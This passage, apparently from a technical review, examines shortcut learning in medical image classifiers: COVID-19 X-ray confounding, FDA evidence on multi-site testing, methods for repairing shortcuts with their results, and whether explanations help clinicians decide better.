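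Even the better results from outside hospitals can make a classifier look more useful than it is. At Indiana, the classifier trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815. It flagged 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases, but also 77% of the patients without pneumonia, so only about one in 77 flagged patients had the disease. This is partly because pneumonia was rare there, which the AUC does not reflect.

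### COVID-19: a large drop, and shortcuts that may survive it

In 2020, many teams built COVID-19 classifiers with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. Joseph Janizek, who helped investigate this, told the Allen School (2021) that such "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

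DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced the approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 112,120 NIH X-rays from before the pandemic with 408 images from a public COVID-19 collection, many of which came from figures in scientific papers. The second dataset should have been safer, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several. The researchers trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on both.

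DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that classifiers trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 in internal tests but only 0.76 on the Spanish images. Classifiers trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the first dataset. The first group lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Using images from a single region did not prevent the drop.

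The researchers then checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same drop. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in how the sources defined a case was not the main cause.

Saliency maps often highlighted the left/right markers on the X-rays, which differed in style between the sources. To test whether the markers affected the classifier's output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive image, it fell only from above 99.9% to 99%. Both shifts were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. This was a single illustrative pair, so it shows that a marker can have a very large effect but not how often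 it decides the result.

The external test exposed the shortcuts that failed in the new images. The researchers warn that part of the remaining performance may also come from shortcuts that work in both datasets. They found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at new hospitals, and that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

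The warning is right in principle, but the evidence for "a minority" is indirect, because a network's ability to detect sex or direction doesn't show how much the COVID-19 classifiers used them. Direction probably didn't raise the external scores. In the Spanish data, 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones were front-to-back. In the first dataset, 26% of the COVID-19 collection and 40% of the NIH images were. A classifier that had learned this shortcut from one dataset would have been misled by it in the other. Patient positioning is more likely to have raised the scores, because it differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets, and moving the shoulders in an image changed the output.

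### How often manufacturers test at several sites

The United States has the most useful public record, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI devices it authorises and publishes summaries of the evidence for most of them. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 1,227 summaries of devices authorised up to July 2025. The share mentioning tests at two or more sites rose from 20% in the early years to over 50%. The share mentioning prospective tests, which collect new data for the test, stayed at around 10%.

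Compared with an earlier review by people, the language model correctly identified 90% of the devices tested at multiple sites but wrongly counted 15% of the others. Correcting for these error rates would change a measured 50% to about 47%, so the errors don't change the overall finding.

An older count looks much less favourable. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed 691 devices authorised by July 2023 and found that 82% of the summaries gave no number of sites. The median among the rest was four sites. Both counts can be right, because Li and colleagues included two more years of devices and also accepted summaries that mentioned several sites without an exact number.

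Tests at several sites can still be small. The median sample size in Lin and colleagues' review was 300. If 300 patients were split evenly across four sites and half the patients at each site had the disease, each site would have about 38 diseased patients. For a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error at each site would be roughly 10 percentage points, too wide to tell a site where the classifier performs well from one where its performance is mediocre.

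A multi-site test may also include hospitals that supplied training images, so it isn't necessarily external. Li and colleagues counted every site where a device was tested, whether or not it had supplied training images. If a site had supplied them, the classifier could have learned patterns specific to that hospital before the test, as the pneumonia classifier did with Mount Sinai and NIH.

Other reviews checked whether devices had any clinical testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found a clinical performance study for 56% of 903 devices, an explicit statement that there was no such study for 24%, and no information for the rest. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) found clinical testing for 29% of 717 radiology devices.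 The reviews cover different devices and probably define clinical testing differently, so I would not treat the two figures as a trend.

In the most recent count, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials. That is weak evidence about how many were validated at multiple sites, because companies can test on stored images from many hospitals without registering a trial. A company may also have run a test that its FDA summary doesn't mention, since summaries average 11 pages and full submissions often run to hundreds.

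### What regulators expect

About 97% of AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, this route doesn't require independent clinical data on performance or safety.

Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in 2026 that developers should validate algorithms in the population that will use them (MedTech Dive, 2026). The agency was then still considering comments on its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the B-list, the lower of its two priority lists. In October 2026, guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026). The agency has also asked for public comment on how to evaluate generative AI devices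 before they go on sale (FDA, 2026).

Testing in the intended population is a sensible expectation, but it wouldn't be enough to catch the marker fault, because hospitals A and B could both have the right patients and still share the habit that makes the classifier look good.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes safety requirements for AI models. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no dedicated public list of approved AI devices, so outsiders can't easily repeat the American counts there. Sivakumar and colleagues report that EU approvals of radiology AI have declined as regulations have changed, while published studies of clinical outcomes have increased. They don't show that the regulations caused either change.

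### Using an audit to choose the sites

An audit can tell a developer which differences between hospitals to look for. The skin-lesion audit found that a photograph's tint changed the classifiers' outputs, so tests at five clinics with the same camera and lamps would be a poor use of money. Two clinics with different equipment could reveal more. The same reasoning applies to the other faults described so far:

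| Audit finding | Choose sites that differ in | Report results separately by |
|---|---|---|
| Tint changes the output | Cameras and lighting | Camera and type of lighting |
| Darker surrounding skin raises the output | Patients' skin tones and photographic exposure | Skin tone under each type of lighting |
| Side markers change the output | Style and position of markers | Marker style, with a repeat test after covering the markers |
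| Chest drains raise the output | Share of patients not yet treated | Patients with and without a drain |

If a clinic has both darker-skinned patients and dimmer lamps, the developer can't tell which of the two caused a low score there. To separate the two effects, the developer needs patients with similar skin tones under different lighting, and patients with different skin tones under similar lighting.

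Testing every combination of attributes quickly increases the size of the test. Three skin tone groups and two types of lighting make six combinations. The developer needs 100 melanomas in each for a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or 600 in total. Photographing every lesion under both types of lighting would reduce that to 300 and compare the lighting more directly. Few developers could afford to do this for every attribute they can think of, and an audit helps them decide which ones are worth the expense.

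FDA summaries rarely include breakdowns of this kind. Lin and colleagues found that only 60 of the 691 devices had any assessment of bias between groups of patients, and only one of those assessments covered skin tone. Most of the devices were for radiology, where skin tone matters less, but only 49 were assessed for bias by sex and 37 for bias by age.

### Can an audit predict the result at a new site?

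A sensible test plan is based on the assumption that audit findings help predict performance at other hospitals. Sourget and colleagues tested a version of that assumption in *Mask of Truth*. They trained chest X-ray classifiers on images from a Spanish hospital after blacking out a rectangle covering the lungs. On similarly masked images from the same hospital, these classifiers still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for detecting fluid around the lungs, even though the most relevant part of the image was missing. They predicted that such classifiers would do badly on X-rays from NIH, because shortcuts often don't work on images from other hospitals.

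| Part of the image used in training | AUC at NIH, fluid around the lungs | AUC at NIH, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the rectangle around the lungs | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Whole image | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Only the exact outline of the lungs | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The prediction was correct for the classifiers trained on images that hid the lungs. But those trained on the exact lung area did about as badly, so using the right part of the image did not guarantee good results at NIH. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers tested every classifier on whole NIH images. For the classifiers trained on masked images, both the hospital and the type of image were new, and the change in image type alone could have lowered their scores.

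The result suggests that if a classifier is still accurate on images without the lungs, its developer has good reason to expect worse performance at other hospitals, but can't tell how much worse. A harder test would be to audit several finished classifiers, record which should fail at which hospitals, and only then run them there. Finding out whether auditing first makes site testing cheaper or more effective would take a trial comparing site testing with and without an audit.

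### Failures nobody thought to name

An audit can't replace tests at other hospitals, because its findings depend on what people notice and can describe. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It used the metal side markers, which were an obvious clue. But when the team divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The clues may have included subtle effects of image processing or compression. An auditor could have found the markers, covered them up and wrongly concluded that the classifier could no longer identify the hospital.

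People can also overlook differences that are easy to see. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41% compared with 33%, so recognizing the department could help a classifier predict the disease. The team did not notice until they went back and looked through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed.

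A test at a hospital with different machines could reveal that a classifier depends on such a difference, even if no one had noticed the difference. But the developer would see only a lower score, and would still have to work out whether the cause was the machines, the patients or the way the hospital recorded its diagnoses. In the COVID-19 study, performance dropped at new hospitals, and the saliency maps and marker swaps then helped to explain why.

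## Whether a fault can be repaired once it is found

A developer who finds that a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains has to remove that reliance without making the classifier worse at recognising a collapsed lung. The skin-lesion audit did not test a repair. Other researchers have tested repairs, mostly on research classifiers whose shortcuts they had added or strengthened themselves. A repair that works well on one network can have almost no effect on another.

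Most repairs require the developer to sort training images into groups by diagnosis and by whether the shortcut is present. For chest drains, this gives four groups: patients with pneumothorax, with or without a drain, and patients without pneumothorax, with or without a drain. The classifier does worst on the two rare groups, which are patients with pneumothorax but no drain and patients who have a drain for some other reason. Ordinary accuracy mostly reflects the large groups, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Researchers therefore calculate accuracy for each group and report the mean (average-group accuracy) and the lowest value (worst-group accuracy).

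### How the main repairs work

The most obvious repair is rebalancing, which means showing the network images from rare groups more often during training. If one group has 392 images and another has 8, each image in the smaller group has to appear 49 times as often, and the network may memorise it.

Deep feature reweighting, a version that takes less computation, retrains only the network's last layer, which multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. This assumes that the earlier layers have learned to detect both the collapsed lung and the drain, and that the last layer merely gives the drain too much weight. The developer retrains this layer on a small set of images, preferably ones the network hasn't seen, with equal numbers from every group, so the smallest group limits the size of the set.

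Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) changes the goal of training. Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

The software gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's loss is high. It also adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant the developer chooses, so the addition is seven times as large for a group of 8 as for a group of 392. The developer has to limit the size of the network's parameters and stop training early, or the network will reduce the loss by memorising the rare images.

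If the shortcut has a fixed outline, such as a hospital tag, the developer can mark it and penalise the network for responding to it. The method, Right for the Right Reasons, adds this penalty to the usual loss:

λ × Σ (mᵢ × gᵢ)².

Here mᵢ is 1 for pixels inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere, gᵢ is how much the logarithm of the output changes when pixel i changes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty can't remove a response to tint or brightness, since the marked region would be the whole image.

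Concept removal works on the network's internal activity, so it can also deal with a tint. As in TCAV, the developer uses images with and without the shortcut to find a direction v that represents it. All of these images should have the same diagnosis, or the direction will partly represent the disease. If a is the activity for an image, z is the average activity for images without the shortcut, and v has length 1, the software replaces a with

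a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v.

Suppose the drain component is 5 in one image and averages 1 in images without drains. The edit sets it to 1 in every image, so later layers can't use it to detect a drain. This needs little or no retraining, but it also removes medical information if the directions for drains and collapsed lungs overlap. A gentler method leaves the activity unchanged and retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to changes along the drain direction v.

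Counterfactual distillation adds new images to the training set. A generator alters each training image until the classifier's output changes, and a teacher, ideally a medical expert, judges whether the disease has changed too. If the generator has erased a chest drain and the output is now "no pneumothorax", a radiologist can see that the lung is still collapsed. The altered image goes into the training set labelled as pneumothorax, which adds a case to the rare group of untreated patients. Nobody has to name the shortcut or label the groups beforehand, and the method can work even if a rare group has no real images.

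### Five repairs on very small datasets

In April 2026, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender of the Technical University of Berlin compared all of these except simple rebalancing and the marked-region penalty in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used five datasets:

- computer-drawn squares, with background brightness as the shortcut;
- portraits of smiling and unsmiling celebrities, with the opacity of a watermark;
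- portraits of blond and other celebrities, with sex;
- lymph-node tissue with and without breast cancer, with the colour cast of two hospitals' images;
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with follicle size.

The researchers made two versions of every dataset except the follicle images. In the two-sided version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images of both classes. In the one-sided version, only one class had this 98% link. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so a rare group had 8 training and 2 validation examples. The follicle images, from toxicity tests on rats, had a natural link between size and stage. That dataset had about 1,200 training images, with 93 in the smallest group.

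The original classifiers did very well in ordinary validation. On the two-sided lymph-node data, however, accuracy fell from 99% on the validation images to 55% on a test set with equal groups. The table gives average-group and then worst-group accuracy on the test images, in per cent, when the repairs had correct group labels. Counterfactual distillation didn't use these labels.

| Dataset | Before repair | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Direction removed | Direction penalised | Counterfactual distillation |
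|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51 / 2 | 52 / 5 | 61 / 50 | 79 / 37 | 80 / 54 | 95 / 88 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68 / 12 | 74 / 50 | 77 / 59 | 85 / 63 | 92 / 81 | 92 / 78 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51 / 7 | 58 / 34 | 56 / 5 | 66 / 28 | 69 / 33 | 80 / 51 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59 / 1 | 58 / 2 | 64 / 43 | 66 / 14 | 81 / 65 | 87 / 84 |
| Blond, two-sided | 73 / 38 | 73 / 36 | 73 / 39 | 74 / 39 | 75 / 56 | 79 / 52 |
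| Blond, one-sided | 76 / 41 | 77 / 42 | 77 / 43 | 77 / 56 | 79 / 66 | 87 / 68 |
| Lymph nodes, two-sided | 55 / 9 | 63 / 23 | 73 / 54 | 72 / 63 | 81 / 69 | 79 / 46 |
| Lymph nodes, one-sided | 75 / 42 | 82 / 61 | 81 / 76 | 82 / 65 | 75 / 55 | 75 / 36 |
| Follicles | 73 / 48 | 83 / 71 | 79 / 67 | 77 / 67 | 80 / 67 | 84 / 67 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the three explanation-based repairs (the last three columns) generally did better than the other two, and that counterfactual distillation did best. It had the highest average-group accuracy in six of the nine rows, but its advantage comes mainly from the squares and celebrity datasets. Across the three rows of medical images, it had the highest mean average-group accuracy (79%) but the lowest mean worst-group accuracy of any repair (50%, compared with 65% for Group DRO). On the one-sided lymph-node data, it reduced worst-group accuracy.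 The researchers inspected the altered images but couldn't find the reason, partly because judging changes in tissue requires a specialist.

The comparison also isn't an independent test of the winning method, counterfactual distillation. Both researchers co-wrote *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, which promotes the method and had already tested it on the same five datasets. In the comparison, the teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, so it provided information that a developer with only biased data wouldn't have. The researchers intended it as a stand-in for a human expert, who would have had to judge 4,000 images, four altered versions of each of 1,000 originals.

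To give every repair the same data, the researchers retrained the last layer on 32 of the original training images. The classifier already got these right in most cases, so there was hardly any loss left to reduce. The researchers acknowledge that this probably made last-layer retraining less effective. It did much better on the follicles, where 372 images were available for retraining.

### Missing labels and two validation images

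Four of the five repairs need correct group labels, which are rarely available in practice. Delzer and Bender tried to produce the labels by clustering saliency maps. This worked almost perfectly for the squares but failed completely for the blond portraits. In one set of smiling portraits, clustering placed 30 images in a rare group, but only 20% of them belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand, helped by knowing which shortcut they were looking for. Clustering the maps of some lymph-node images grouped together those with a black bar across them, an artefact nobody had planned to study.

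Poor labels can make a repair harmful. Penalising the shortcut's direction raised average-group accuracy on the follicles from 73% to 80% with correct labels, but lowered it to 69% with labels from clustering.

The tiny validation groups also made it hard to choose settings for each repair, because the developer normally keeps the version that does best on the validation images. With two images in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a classifier that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time. If a developer tries 20 such classifiers and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Unreliable selection affected even the follicle results, where removing the direction gave 77% with the selected settings but would have given 81% with a different way of calculating the direction. Methods with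 few settings, such as Group DRO, were less affected.

### Chest drains and other medical shortcuts

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) repaired pneumothorax classifiers that had learned to use chest drains. Their method adjusts the network's scores without changing the network. Suppose 75% of training patients with a drain have pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without a drain. The classifier learns these starting probabilities along with the signs of disease. To remove them, the developer converts each score to odds and divides by the odds for the patient's group. For a patient with a drain, a score of 0.75 gives odds of 3. The group's odds are also 3, so the adjusted odds are 1 and the adjusted score is 0.5. A score of 0.25 for a patient without a drain also becomes 0.5. In both cases, the rest of the image had given no evidence for or against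 pneumothorax.

Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible version of this adjustment to validation images, then tested it on cases where the shortcut is misleading, namely untreated patients with pneumothorax and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. The AUC rose from 0.23, far worse than guessing, to 0.73, which supports the idea that the network had learned signs of the disease as well as the drain. The adjustment also did better than last-layer retraining on a score that combined easy and misleading cases (0.73 against 0.56).

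On easy cases, where judging by the drain gives the right answer, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. A developer who judged the repair on an ordinary internal test, where most cases are easy, would probably reject it. The test sets had only 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain. The method also requires a person or another classifier to determine whether each new patient has a drain.

Combining repairs may help. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, split a network's internal features into one part for the disease and another for the shortcut, and penalised any statistical dependence between them. They tested this on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut, and on retinal scans. Rebalancing combined with this separation worked better than rebalancing alone and took a similar amount of computation. The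 methods also differed in how well they separated the features, which the accuracy figures didn't show.

### Reveal2Revise: finding, modelling, repairing and testing again

Reveal2Revise is a procedure that connects the audit to the repair. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended it to reduce the amount of labelling by hand. It has four steps:

1. Software looks for unusual patterns in the classifier's explanations or internal features, and an expert decides whether each one is a shortcut or a rare but valid sign.
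2. From a few example images, the software calculates a direction for the shortcut and ranks the other images by how strongly they show it. People check the top-ranked images and correct the labels, and the software recalculates the direction. It can also mark where the shortcut is in each image.
3. The developer repairs the classifier, using the labels, the direction or the marked regions.
4. The developer tests it again on clean images and on images with the shortcut added to every class, and returns to the first step if faults remain.

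The team ran this on skin lesions, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings. The search found real shortcuts, including rulers beside melanomas and plasters beside benign moles. The ranking also revealed rulers and pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed. However, the published accuracy figures for repairs cover only planted faults. For skin lesions, the planted fault was a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, in 20% of the melanoma images. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of three types of network, first on clean images and then on images with the circle.

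| Repair | ResNet50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 28 | 85 / 25 | 81 / 27 |
| Marked region penalised | 84 / 51 | 82 / 73 | 77 / 59 |
| Direction penalised | 86 / 76 | 82 / 64 | 81 / 31 |
| Direction removed from every image | 82 / 59 | 42 / 58 | 81 / 30 |
| Direction removed only under set conditions, such as a visible circle | 87 / 60 | 84 / 59 | 81 / 30 |

Penalising the direction nearly solved the problem for ResNet50 but barely helped the vision transformer, a newer type of network. Removing the direction from every image cut VGG16's accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%, because the repair also suppressed valid features that overlap with the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. Limiting the removal to certain images prevented nearly all of this damage.

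The vision transformer results also show why an explanation score can't confirm a repair. After the team penalised the direction, the transformer's measured sensitivity to it fell from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The direction probably captured only part of what the network used to detect the circle.

### After the repair

A developer should audit a repaired classifier again as if it were new. If Pahde and colleagues had tested VGG16 only on images with the black circle, removing the direction would have looked like a clear improvement, from 25% to 58%. The second audit should therefore look for lost abilities and new shortcuts as well as the original fault. A direct check, such as shifting the tint of every image, is quick to repeat, but an audit like the one of the skin-lesion classifiers needs a new image generator.

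The repaired classifier also needs fresh test data. If a developer compares several repairs on the same test images and keeps the best one, the score of the repaired classifier on those images is likely to be too high. The new test set should include enough cases from the rare groups, because even with 100 images in a group and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Other hospitals have to test the repaired classifier too, since their earlier results describe the old one.

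Collecting better training data is often wiser than repairing the classifier. If there are only eight X-rays of untreated pneumothorax, reweighting can't show the network what other untreated patients look like, and generated images may contain errors. A few hundred real cases would help with training, choosing settings and testing. New data are also the better choice if the diseased and healthy images come from different sources, as in the early COVID-19 datasets. If one shortcut, such as the side markers, were removed, the network could still use the other differences between the sources. Collecting both kinds of image at the same hospitals, with the same machines, would remove many of these differences at once.

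Sometimes the developer should abandon the model. If its accuracy falls to chance once patients are matched on everything except the disease, the classifier has nothing worth keeping. A new one trained on better data might still work if doctors can see the disease in such images. But for a task like predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays, where there is no plausible sign to learn, a network given more data would only find more coincidences.

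## Why knowing what a classifier relies on is not yet help for a clinician

Suppose an audit shows that a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains. The developer can repair the classifier, retrain it on better data or abandon it. It is harder for a radiologist to use this finding when a patient with a drain gets a high score. Many patients with drains do have a pneumothorax, so the score may be correct even if the classifier relied on the drain. The radiologist knows to be careful with the score but still doesn't know whether this patient's lung has collapsed.

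| | Developer's audit | Clinician's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the explanation | Engineers and medical specialists | The clinician treating the patient |
| Cases | Hundreds or thousands of images | One patient |
| Time available | Weeks or months | Usually minutes |
| Success | Finding a real fault | A better decision than with plain advice |
| Cost of an error | Wasted work, or a fault that later tests may still catch | A missed disease or unnecessary treatment |

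### Many images or one patient

In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against showing explanations to clinicians. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), a reply to it, summarises their argument that explanations can help people understand a model in general but not judge a single prediction. On this argument, users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for the case in front of them, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues wanted thorough validation in varied populations instead.

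Part of the difference is that a developer can check many images, while a radiologist has only one. In an invented example, a heatmap marks the drain in 60% of images with drains if the classifier relies on drains, and in 20% if it doesn't. A developer who checks 100 of these images will find about 60 marked drains or about 20, and can easily tell which kind of classifier it is. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, a marked drain in one image makes reliance 75% likely (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)), so a radiologist who concluded that the classifier relies on drains would be wrong one time in four.

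Checking more images doesn't correct every error, because some explanation methods highlight a hospital tag even when it doesn't affect the classifier's output. The developer can test for this by removing the tag and seeing whether the output changes, but a clinician rarely has the tools or the time to do so.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't show whether the diagnosis is correct. In the skin-lesion audit, Scanoma flagged one lesion for medically sensible reasons, but the lesion was benign.

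Rajpurkar, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, similarly says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Some clinical practices were already using these maps as a quality check on software that reads chest X-rays.

Pierce and colleagues, whose work the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises, argue that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about the current patient, and that the best reason to want an explanation is that it could improve care for future patients. Auditing a classifier before multi-site validation fits that purpose. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations more broadly, note that developers can use them to discard a clinically implausible model before paying for a trial.

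### Replies in defence of explained advice

Cinà and colleagues accept that clinicians may misread explanations of single predictions, but reply that this mostly happens with images, where a heatmap shows a location but not what the classifier detected there. Entries in a health record have clear meanings. If an explanation shows that a risk score depends mainly on body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense for the patient. The doctor may also notice that the software treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, and give the score less weight.

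This is a good argument for explaining advice based on health records, because the explanation gives the doctor something specific to check. The argument applies only partly to images. A dermatologist has some reason to doubt the advice if the heatmap is centred on a ruler, but little reason to trust it just because the heatmap is centred on the mole. A counterfactual image shows more, though the dermatologist would still have to decide whether its difference from the original matters for this mole.

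Doctors can recognise some bad reasons for a prediction. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) recounts the case of a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care. But this fault affected the whole model, so a developer could have found it before any doctor used the software, rather than relying on a clinician to notice it while treating patients.

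Another reply is that clinicians have to justify their decisions to patients, and sometimes to a court. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. Some supporters argue that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque system has no reasoning to examine or rebut. Opponents answer that the legal question is whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, which doesn't require knowing how a device works.

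Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with the opponents, provided that a clinician makes the decision and also uses other information. They compare opaque AI with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors use them without giving up their own judgement. The comparison is imperfect because experts can explain their recommendations. But a heatmap is a poor justification for a decision. A patient or a court would probably find it more useful to know that the software was right for 90% of similar patients than to see which part of the lung was highlighted.

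Clinicians may also refuse to use an opaque tool, and then its accuracy doesn't help anyone. According to *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging*, a clinician who doesn't understand how an algorithm reached a diagnosis will probably rely on their own expertise instead. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones, but doctors may feel differently.

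If doctors often refuse to use classifiers, an explanation could improve decisions just by persuading them to use a good one. Good validation results might also persuade them, with less risk of misleading them. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression that an after-the-fact explanation can leave. A doctor with that impression may follow the classifier when doubt would be wiser.

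### The American rule on reviewing the basis of advice

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, the fourth of which concerns the reasons for its recommendations. As quoted in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient. The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January.

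This is a condition for an exemption, though people often treat it as a rule of thumb for all medical AI. Software that analyses medical images can't get the exemption because it fails the first criterion, so an image classifier remains a regulated device however good its explanations are.

The guidance is still useful as a description of what reviewing the basis of advice would involve. FDA recommends, without requiring it, that the software or its labelling describe in plain language:

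- the intended use, users and patients;
- the input data and their required quality;
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies.

The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It shows the doctor how the patient's details match the criteria in a treatment guideline and whether any expected information is missing from the record.

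Most of this evidence is about the software in general, and audits and multi-site tests can supply some of it. Evidence about the individual patient is harder to provide for an image classifier, because a neural network has no written criteria that a doctor could compare with the patient's X-ray, and a heatmap is a weak substitute.

FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The agency is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it says increases in urgent situations. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many healthcare settings. The same concern applies to any advice that comes with an explanation, because an explanation nobody has time to examine can't work as a check but may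 still make the advice look better supported.

### When an explanation improves accuracy

An explanation can help clinicians when the AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *A* the clinician's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and *R* the clinician's accuracy on cases where it is wrong. The accuracy of the clinician and the AI as a team is

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*R*.

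Adding an explanation doesn't change the prediction, so *p* stays the same. The explanation improves accuracy only if

*p* × (change in *A*) + (1 − *p*) × (change in *R*) > 0.

Suppose an explanation makes the advice more convincing. *A* rises from 0.95 to 0.97, and *R* falls from 0.40 to 0.30. If the AI is right for 85% of patients, the team's accuracy rises from 86.75% to 86.95%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. If the AI is right for 80%, the team's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 83.6%. For every 1,000 patients, the changes are:

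| AI accuracy | More correct decisions when the AI is right | More mistakes when the AI is wrong | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 10 | +8 |
| 85% | 17 | 15 | +2 |
| 80% | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| 70% | 14 | 30 | −16 |

This explanation does more harm than good if the AI's accuracy is below the break-even accuracy, which is the fall in *R* divided by the sum of the fall in *R* and the rise in *A*. Here that is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 0.833.

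A classifier's accuracy can drop at a new hospital, so an explanation that helped where the developer tested it may be harmful elsewhere, even if doctors respond to it in the same way. In practice, *A* and *R* would probably change too, because the new hospital may have harder cases or more experienced doctors. These figures are invented, and only experiments that include wrong advice can measure the real ones.

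### Following advice more often, or more wisely

Measuring how often clinicians follow the AI doesn't show whether they benefit from it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes this point with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. If such an AI made a yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 300 patients, it would get 200 right. A doctor who followed it for 200 patients and rejected only the 100 wrong answers would diagnose all 300 correctly. A doctor who followed and rejected it for the same numbers of patients, but rejected 100 right answers, would diagnose only 100 correctly.

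Higher accuracy doesn't prove that clinicians are better at recognising wrong advice. Suppose an explanation makes doctors more willing to follow all advice on yes-or-no diagnoses, so that they follow correct advice more often (*A* rises by 0.03) and reject wrong advice less often (*R* falls by 0.03). If the AI is 85% accurate, the accuracy of the doctors' decisions rises by 2.1 percentage points, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues show in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that following advice more often can raise expected accuracy in this way. A hospital might get the same gain by telling its doctors to overrule the software less often.

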